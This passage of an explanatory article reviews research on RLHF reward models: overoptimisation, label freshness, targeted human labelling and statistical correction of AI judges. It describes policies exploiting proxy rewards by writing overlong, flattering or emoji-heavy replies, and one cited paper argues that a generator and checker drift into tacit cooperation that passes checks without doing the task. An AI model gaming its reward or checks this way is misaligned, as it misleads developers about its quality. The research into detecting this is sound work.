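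*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that the influence of a poor starting model fades quickly over successive rounds of training. But the proof concerns how reliably a model produces the response it rates highest, and a model could do that every time while still rating flattery too highly.

### When verification can replace human data

The strongest objection to this argument is that developers don't train on raw model output. In 2024, Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* argued that fears of model collapse were overstated because AI companies check synthetic data before using it, especially in mathematics and coding. Checking an answer is often much easier than writing one, so a good verifier might provide what new human data otherwise would.

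*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) tests this idea in theory and in experiments. In its linear regression setting, a model generates labels, a verifier accepts those close to its own predictions, and the next model trains only on the accepted labels. One round can produce a better model than the one fitted to real data, because the verifier removes many of the random errors.

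Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", the middle of the range that the verifier considers plausible. If that center is the true value, the model keeps improving until it reaches it. If the center is off by some amount, the model ends up off by the same amount, and a stricter verifier only gets it there faster. This matches the fixed judge in the earlier table, whose bias enters once and stays. A short trial can therefore mislead, because a slightly biased verifier may help for several rounds before its bias outweighs the reduction in noise.

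Their image experiment began with a model trained on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the generated pictures. The researchers used FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The final model scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Training without a verifier made the model much worse.

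The best verifier was trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and some led to early plateaus or decline. In a second experiment, on news summaries, the verifier scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary from the original dataset. In both experiments, real data entered through the verifier instead of the training set, so it was still needed, although verification got more use out of it.

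Code and formal proofs are different because the verifier doesn't have to learn from human examples. A proof checker tests every step against fixed rules, and a test suite runs the program and compares its output with the expected result. Neither depends on the model that wrote the answer, and training more models doesn't change the rules. Their bias in the regression calculation is therefore close to zero, and it can't build up over generations. Tests can still miss bugs, and a policy can learn to exploit the gaps. But training with checkable rewards can tolerate a moderate number of wrong labels in some settings, according to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

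No program can check whether a story is moving, whether a reply is tactful or how much risk an adviser should mention, so the verifier has to be a person or a model trained on people's judgments. A model has its own bias, and adding a second model as a check may not solve this. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a generator and a checker tend to settle into tacit cooperation, where the output passes the check without doing the task well.

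Questions of taste and value may also have no single correct answer for a verifier to converge to. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no one "true model" of natural language. In the short-story experiment, the seven readers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.07 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers checked for careless work and concluded that the readers mostly valued different things. A reward model can represent this disagreement by giving the two stories similar scores, but a verifier that accepts one and rejects the other can't.

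## Why human labels must cover the current model's responses

A reward model can diverge from human judgment even if people supply every label. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of plain paragraphs may have to score tables once the policy starts to produce them. This mismatch between the training data and the responses being scored is called distribution shift. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by favouring responses that the reward model scores too highly.

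Suppose the longer of two labelled responses is usually better, because the shorter ones leave things out. The reward model learns to score longer responses higher, so the policy writes longer and longer responses, until they exceed the length of any that people compared. Their scores keep rising, even though every label was right and readers would now prefer shorter responses.

### How far the policy has moved

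Researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. They sample responses from the current policy, calculate how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the policy always gives a response that the starting model gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

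Small changes in word probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose the starting model continues a sentence with "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40%, and the policy now chooses "mat" 90% of the time and "sofa" 10%. The divergence for that word is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. If all 200 words of a response shift by that much, the total is 45 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as this distance grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used labels from a larger "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

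If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5 and assumes that the proxy score rises in proportion to d, which was roughly true at larger distances.

| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True score |
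|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.51 |

The true score peaks at about 7 nats and falls back to zero at about 55. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln(n) − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The true score again rose and then fell, following d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true score, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

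Random error in the proxy could explain why true quality improves less than the proxy predicts, but probably not why it falls. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, selecting for a high score selects equally for quality and noise, so the policy gets half the predicted improvement. If the noise is also normally distributed, quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their experiments, the usual penalty on divergence from the initial policy acted like early stopping and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

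### Labelling more of the old responses

In the same experiments, larger sets of comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it.

But the returns diminish quickly if all the labels are on the starting model's responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain this with a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a label on one response gives no information about any other. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than the best of those. The expected quality of the best of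 m random draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above average. This limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%.

Picking the best of m responses produces a divergence of roughly ln(m) nats. The divergence that the labels can support therefore grows with the logarithm of their number, so ten times as many labels allow only 2.3 more nats.

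Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true score that best-of-n reached, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57%, which is good evidence that returns diminish sharply.

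Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so the theory is pessimistic in that respect. It also assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about the quality of the responses. The limit no longer applies if they train a policy, look at its new responses and label those.

### Fresh labels every week

Anthropic adopted this approach early. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first tested how far they could trust a reward model built on human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. The models' scores for the policy agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other did.

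They attributed this to the data containing too few high-scoring responses. So about once a week, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model on all of them. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

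They then ran a controlled test with two reward models. The first trained on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of early models' responses. The second trained on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, responses that an earlier reward model had picked as best, and policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, even though that model had seen only a third as many comparisons of early responses. In this case, better coverage helped more than additional labels of early responses.

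The final reward model still agreed with people less often on newer responses, with an accuracy of 74% on the early models' responses, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on those from the weekly rounds. The reward model had trained on all three kinds, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason. As responses improve, the differences between them get smaller and harder to judge. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs when they had called one response significantly better, but on only 55% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure.

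Meta also collected comparisons weekly, and warned in its report that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without labels on the latest policy's responses. It still kept the public datasets it had started with, which compared other models' responses, because it found that they did no harm and hoped they would make the reward model harder to exploit.

Discarding older data did hurt the policy. Its third version trained only on the best responses from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

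*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' responses in each round and made the prompts harder as the models improved. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, while DPO, which trains the policy directly, used only the latest batches. This makes sense if old comparisons still help a reward model learn what people like but mostly contain text that the policy no longer writes.

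### Reports from 2026

Meta has since published a much more detailed record, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared responses in batches, and after each batch Meta trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table shows how often four of these reward models agreed with the annotators on comparisons from existing conversations.

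| Latest labels in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that had agreed with annotators almost three-quarters of the time was not far above chance on a new batch within a month. Its accuracy recovered once that batch was added to the training data, and held steady on the older batches. When annotators themselves chatted with the characters, agreement on future batches was even lower, at 50% to 55%.

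The changing policy is probably not the only reason. Between batches, the users' conversations changed, Meta slightly adjusted its guidelines, and the characters became able to send pictures. The table is strong evidence that reward models for a live product go out of date quickly, but it can't separate these causes. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Meta had discarded the old labels.

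Version 12 of the model trained by Nie and colleagues shows overoptimisation with real users. Their reward models normally preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's 50% to 65% of the time. For version 12, the rate rose to 70.7% on users' conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. In a week-long trial, among users who engaged with the model, those given version 12 did so 2.9% less than those given the existing version. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta now treats a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the rates for users' and testers' conversations, as a warning.

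The prompts need to be recent too. In another trial, Meta trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement among active users. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like new policies. Much of the overestimate arose because the reward model had scored single replies in conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the new policy.

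Engagement is a questionable target, because people may keep talking to a chatbot that isn't good for them. Meta's gains are therefore limited evidence of better quality, but the reward models failed on later batches whether or not engagement is a good target.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how often developers should collect labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to supply the labels in place of people. One method collected every label on the starting model's responses. A second trained a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons and collected the next labels on its responses. A third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The second and third methods, which collected labels on updated models' responses, did much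 better than the first.

A fourth method also chose the most informative pairs to label, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched the first method with 200,000. That tenfold saving comes from both fresher and better-chosen labels, so it overstates the effect of freshness alone. Fresh labels alone also didn't prevent collapse. With earlier versions of the continuous method, performance rose and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small constant to the signal that reinforces each response.

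Repeated collection is also slow and expensive, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a cheaper partial remedy. It gives old labels more weight when the current policy is likely to write the labelled responses. If tables appeared in 2% of the labelled responses but half of the policy's new ones, comparisons of tables would count about 25 times as much. Periodically retraining the reward model this way improved results on summarisation and chat. But reweighting can't help with responses that nobody has labelled, and the result depends on fewer old comparisons as the policy moves further from the one that wrote them.

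### Whether to keep the old labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether old labels still matter when a developer collects fresh ones every round. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model, reset the policy to its starting point and trained it against the new reward model. They compared three sets of training labels:

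- only the 1,000 labels from the latest round
- a sample of constant size, drawn equally from all rounds so far
- all labels so far, which makes 4,000 by the fourth round

They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds (four for the version with only the latest labels) and measured the true score on 2,000 other instructions.

Keeping all the labels worked best, most clearly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's true score turned negative, but by the fourth round the policy's true score stayed positive at these distances with all three sets of labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and true scores remained after the fourth.

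The constant-size sample helps explain why keeping everything worked. By the fourth round, it contained about 250 labels from each round, so three-quarters of it was old. It still did slightly better than 1,000 fresh labels, which suggests that old labels were about as useful as new ones. One likely reason is that the policy restarted each time and passed through the kinds of responses that earlier rounds had covered. But the sample did worse than the full set, so much of the benefit of keeping everything seems to come from having more labels. The benefit of more labels may be unusually large here, because 1,000 is below the 2,000 or so that Gao's proxies needed to do much better than chance.

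Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping old reward models instead of old labels, by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging did about as well as using only the latest reward model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did almost as well as keeping all the labels by the fourth round.

Resetting the policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, an overoptimised policy rarely recovered. Its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, despite a new reward model and fresh labels. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. If a policy gives nearly the same response every time, comparing two responses reveals little, and reinforcement learning has no better responses to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting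 point gave steady improvement on average, but couldn't rescue the worst runs.

### What old labels contribute

This resembles accumulation in generators, where old data helps by diluting the errors in the latest model's output. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model labelled every round, so the new labels had no accumulated errors to dilute. Instead, the old labels made the dataset larger and covered responses missing from the newest batch.

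The results therefore don't show that a developer can keep the original human labels and let a model label the rest. If the first reward model overrates very long answers and also labels the new pairs, the next reward model learns the same mistake, as in the earlier example of a bonus for length. The original human labels include no answers that long, so they can't correct the mistake, but a person could correct it by comparing two of the new answers.

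The models in this experiment were also tiny by current standards, and the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. Its scores are consistent, while people disagree and change their minds. It is a reward model with limited training data, so at 200 nats its "true" score is partly extrapolation too. Gao and colleagues add that a simulated labeller can't reveal cases where people's labels differ from what they want.

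Both simulations and data from Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's annotators suggest that fresh labels are valuable. The evidence for keeping old labels is weaker, because neither company reports a direct test of discarding them. But keeping them requires only storage and some extra training of the reward model, while replacing them would cost a dollar or more per comparison.

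## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Human labels are most useful on comparisons that an AI judge would get wrong. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 comparisons and makes 20,000 mistakes. If a developer picks 6,000 of these pairs at random for people to label, people will correct about 1,200 mistakes. If the developer can instead find a group of pairs in which half of the judge's labels are wrong, labeling 6,000 pairs from that group will correct about 3,000.

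Even if each of the 6,000 human labels corrected a mistake, 14,000 mistakes would remain. A small share of human labels can therefore bring a large dataset close to human quality only if what a model learns from the corrections also applies to pairs nobody checked.

### Finding doubtful labels with a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, introduced a method from Microsoft whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Developers start with unlabelled pairs of responses and work through these steps:

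1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes a good response.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels, then score the same pairs with it. They rank the pairs by the gap between the score of the response GPT-4o preferred and the score of the other one.
3. Pairs with a large positive gap keep their AI labels, which are usually right.
4. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the gap is small or negative. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, a program reverses the label without asking anyone.
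5. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the more reliable AI labels. They then rank the pairs again and repeat.

This can expose mistakes because a reward model mostly learns patterns that many labels share. A label that contradicts those patterns tends to get a small or negative gap, even though the reward model trained on it.

The researchers tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, and TL;DR contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

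| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the training set | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Share with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Test accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Test accuracy, targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy win rate, random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
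| Policy win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rate is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's. Another reward model, trained on the fully relabelled dataset, reached a test accuracy of 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

Per human label, the targeted method raised test accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random labels added only about one point of accuracy on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

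But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of pairs. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the random version only mixed human labels with GPT-4o's, while the targeted version also gave human labels extra weight and left out doubtful AI labels. These additions made a large difference in a separate test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels. The full method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF after five rounds, while the same targeting without either addition reached 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A fairer comparison would have given the random sample the same extra weight and filtering.

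Nobody labelled anything new for this experiment, including the "human" labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the published labels, then reversed every label that the model contradicted, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the revised labels as the correct answers, in place of labels from human annotators.

The published labels were revised with a reward model because they contain many mistakes, which would otherwise collect among the hard pairs that the method sends to people. That is a real problem, but the revision makes the task easier, since the next reward model learns from labels that an earlier one has already made consistent. Anthropic's own reward model agreed with crowdworkers on only 67% to 74% of comparisons, so the revision is probably a large part of why accuracy reached 90%. In a real project, people would make many of their mistakes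 on the pairs that the method selects.

### Using human labels to guide AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used real annotators and far more data. Its 40 million pairs came from over 40 public sources, and people checked fewer than 500,000 of them.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. The developers call the labels that people checked "gold" and those from AI judges "silver". In each round, they trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. They then added unchecked pairs similar to the gold ones, focusing on the model's mistakes. They added eight for each gold pair it got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. AI judges then labelled the new pairs, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

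The second stage used no new human labels. The developers trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. If the existing best reward model agreed with a label, they could also keep the pair without using the AI judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

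People therefore checked less than 2% of that number. The true figure may be about 0.4%, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

A test on the first stage shows how much these labels contributed. The scores are averages over public benchmarks for reward models.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
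| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels without human guidance gave only 74.5, so the large gain depended on knowing which labels were wrong.

The help annotators received also mattered. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Adding written guidance for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and also adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. Quick labels from crowdworkers may therefore improve a reward model much less than these results suggest.

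Filtering by agreement also relied on the gold labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the developers used two older reward models as the filter instead, those figures fell to 71% and 60%. Agreement between two models is weak evidence unless at least one of them was trained on good human labels.

These results apply best to questions with fairly clear answers, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The developers classified about three-quarters of all the pairs as objective.

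### Sending low-confidence items to people

Routing gives each item to either a person or an AI judge, depending on which is likely to label it better. The simplest predictor of this is the judge's confidence.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on fact-checking, where the right answer is clearer than for preferences. An AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, 50 times each. Its confidence for each sentence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

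The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

In the best mix, people labeled about 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. A much higher cutoff would have sent more sentences to people and lowered accuracy, because people were less accurate than the AI on most sentences. When raters could see search results and quotations that the AI had found, the mix reached 91.3% accuracy. Showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

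Newer methods let developers set a limit on the error rate in advance. *HyPAC* (2026) routes each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, with a guaranteed cap on annotation error. The guarantee in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) holds even if a judge's confidence scores are inaccurate. Both generally count a label that differs from the human one as an error, which suits classification better than questions on which people disagree.

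A judge's stated confidence can be almost useless. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and below 1 when it gave only a weak hint. The predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

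Lail also separates two reasons for doubt: a judge may lack information about what people would choose, or people may be divided. Human labels can supply missing information, but if people split evenly between two responses, another hundred labels will only confirm the split. On 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, Lail estimated how much of the doubt came from missing information. For the same number of labels, choosing items by that estimate removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the more complicated method has not yet been shown to beat this simpler one on real data.

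### Whether selection beats a random choice

RLTHF starts by having an AI label every pair. In active learning, developers instead choose which pairs to label and train only on those.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models from 12 families answer each prompt. They used a reward model to estimate the quality of each response and the uncertainty of each estimate, then chose two responses for labelling. Their two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

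RLTHF instead sends people the pairs with small gaps, because a small gap suggests that an existing label may be wrong. When the goal is to choose pairs to train on, a large gap makes it more likely that one response is clearly better, so the pair is a clearer example.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs to label when the pairs came from the policy's own responses. The method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implicit reward. It didn't consistently beat random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in a small model, Gemma 2B, whose average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points with random selection.

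The pool of responses probably explains much of the difference. Responses from thirty models of very different quality form many pairs, some much more useful than others, while one policy's responses are more alike. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

Other results are more positive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports gains over several selection rules on Anthropic's data, and Asghari and colleagues needed a tenth as many labels when they combined selection with fresh responses. Models did the labelling or scoring in all four studies, so there is little direct evidence of how much human labour active selection saves.

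### Mistakes that a judge makes with confidence

Any method that selects comparisons by a judge's uncertainty will miss the mistakes the judge makes with confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and people never saw roughly 125 of them because those sentences were above the confidence cutoff. Even with perfect human raters, the combined human and AI ratings could have reached only 93.5% accuracy.

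RLTHF has a similar weakness. If GPT-4o consistently overrates flattering responses, the reward model learns to reward flattery. A pair in which GPT-4o wrongly preferred the flattering response then gets a large positive gap and keeps its label. A correct label favouring a blunter response may fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the program could reverse it.

Xu and colleagues ask people to check some pairs from the top of the ranking before the first round. But that sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs for HH-RLHF. Checking it would probably reveal whether the judge had misunderstood the task, but a mistake that affects 1% of the pairs would appear in the sample only once or twice.

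A second AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on 5,003 items that people had already rated. One was Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

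Passing Jev's uncertain items to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cutoff. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may only be differences in rating habits, because most of the judges tended to score lower than people did. People would have to label some of these items to find out.

The retrieval step in *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers more protection. It looks for mistakes the reward model made on pairs that people have labelled, however confident the model was. If the model got a pair wrong with 99% confidence, the step retrieves eight similar pairs. This still depends on the gold labels containing at least one example of each kind of mistake.

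The most direct safeguard is to have people label a randomly chosen set of pairs, including ones on which every model agrees. If a mistake affects 2% of these pairs, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Developers would need a larger sample to tell a pattern from ordinary disagreement, but they could also use that sample to correct the judge's results statistically.

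### Why 6% may not be enough

The reported percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Work | Reported share | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 6–7% of pairs | Published human labels, 20–25% of them reversed |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | under 2% of the final training set | Annotators with AI tools |
| Jain and colleagues | 15% of sentences | Crowdworkers, about 5.5 ratings per sentence |
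| Melikidze and colleagues | one-sixth of the labelled data | A language model |

The number of ratings per item can by itself greatly change how much labelling is needed. Labelling 280 sentences at 5.5 ratings each takes about 1,540 ratings, 80% as many as rating all 1,918 sentences once.

Dataset size has an even larger effect. The 6% in RLTHF is about 9,700 labels, all from the random quarter of HH-RLHF that the researchers used for the rounds. People therefore labelled 24% of that quarter, about as many pairs as GPT-4o had probably got wrong in it. The reward model with 89.6% accuracy also came from this quarter, so without the other three-quarters the researchers would have reported the same accuracy with 24% human labels.

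A developer with 10,000 pairs shouldn't expect 600 human labels to have the same effect, and one with 10 million pairs may not need 600,000. The number of human labels matters as well as their share, as with real examples for generators.

The training method matters too. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to spread a small set of labels to other pairs. In a small human evaluation, one policy trained this way with IPO, a variant of DPO, won 76.2% of comparisons against a policy trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the small set. Policies trained with DPO itself were more sensitive to mistakes in the spread labels.

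Judge quality seems to matter less, at least within a narrow range. GPT-4o mini's labels initially gave accuracy 2.6 points lower than GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points lower on TL;DR. With 10% human labels, RLTHF almost eliminated both gaps. But RLTHF relies on the judge being right on the easy pairs, which may not be the case in a specialised field or for users whose tastes the judge predicts badly.

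The biggest gap in the evidence concerns recursive training. RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2 retrain their reward models several times, but always on a fixed collection of responses. In a real loop, the policy generates new responses, and the old corrections may not apply to them, much as Meta's reward models for character chats went out of date within a month. The share of human labels that worked in the first round may also be too small later, when responses are better and harder to tell apart.

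Confident mistakes could also build up over the rounds. A fixed share of human labels limits a repeated bias only if those labels cover every kind of pair. If people never label the pairs on which the judge is confidently wrong, the human share for those pairs is zero, whatever the overall percentage. The bias there can then grow as if there were no human labels, unless corrections on other pairs happen to carry over. Setting aside part of each round's labeling budget for random pairs keeps that share above zero.

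## Using human labels to correct an AI judge

A random sample of human-labelled pairs can expose an AI judge's confident mistakes and also help correct the judge. If the judge labels the same pairs, developers can measure how far its choices differ from people's on average and subtract the difference. Pairs labelled by both people and the judge are called audited pairs.

Adding human labels to AI labels dilutes the judge's bias but does not remove it. Suppose an AI judge prefers response A in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 audited pairs, the judge also prefers A in 70%, but people prefer it in 62%. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human labels gives 69.6%, and counting each human label four times, as in RLTHF, gives 68.7%. The human labels would need seven-eighths of the total weight to bring the result down to 63%. Subtracting the 8-point difference found in the audit from the judge's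 70% gives 62%.

### Correcting an average

Write 1 for a label that favours A and 0 for one that favours B. With N pairs that only the judge has labelled and n audited pairs, the estimate is:

corrected average = (average judge label over the N pairs) + (average of human label minus judge label over the n audited pairs)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) popularised this method in machine learning. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, because the second term cancels any bias in the first.

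In the example, the corrected average is 70 − 8 = 62%, the same as the average from the 500 human labels alone. Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge had instead preferred A in 72% of the audited pairs, the random sample would probably contain a slightly larger share of pairs that favour A than the other 10,000. The correction would then be −10 points and the estimate 60%.

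The variance of the estimate is:

(variance of human minus judge) / n + (variance of the judge's labels) / N

For labels of 0 or 1, the variance of the difference is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same exact formula. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs, this variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of the corrected estimate is then 0.0936/500 + 0.21/10,000, or about 0.00021.

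A single human label has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356, so the corrected estimate is as precise as an average of about 1,130 human labels. Its 95% margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the 500 human labels alone. The judge's uncorrected average has a smaller margin, 0.9 points, but it is centered on the wrong value.

With 68% agreement, the corrected estimate uses 500 human labels but is only as precise as an estimate from about 360 human labels alone. When the judge and people disagree this often, the difference between their labels varies more than the human labels do, so subtracting the judge's label adds noise. In this example, the judge has to agree with people on at least 77% of pairs before the basic correction is more precise than using the human labels alone.

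### Choosing how much to rely on the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the judge a weight λ:

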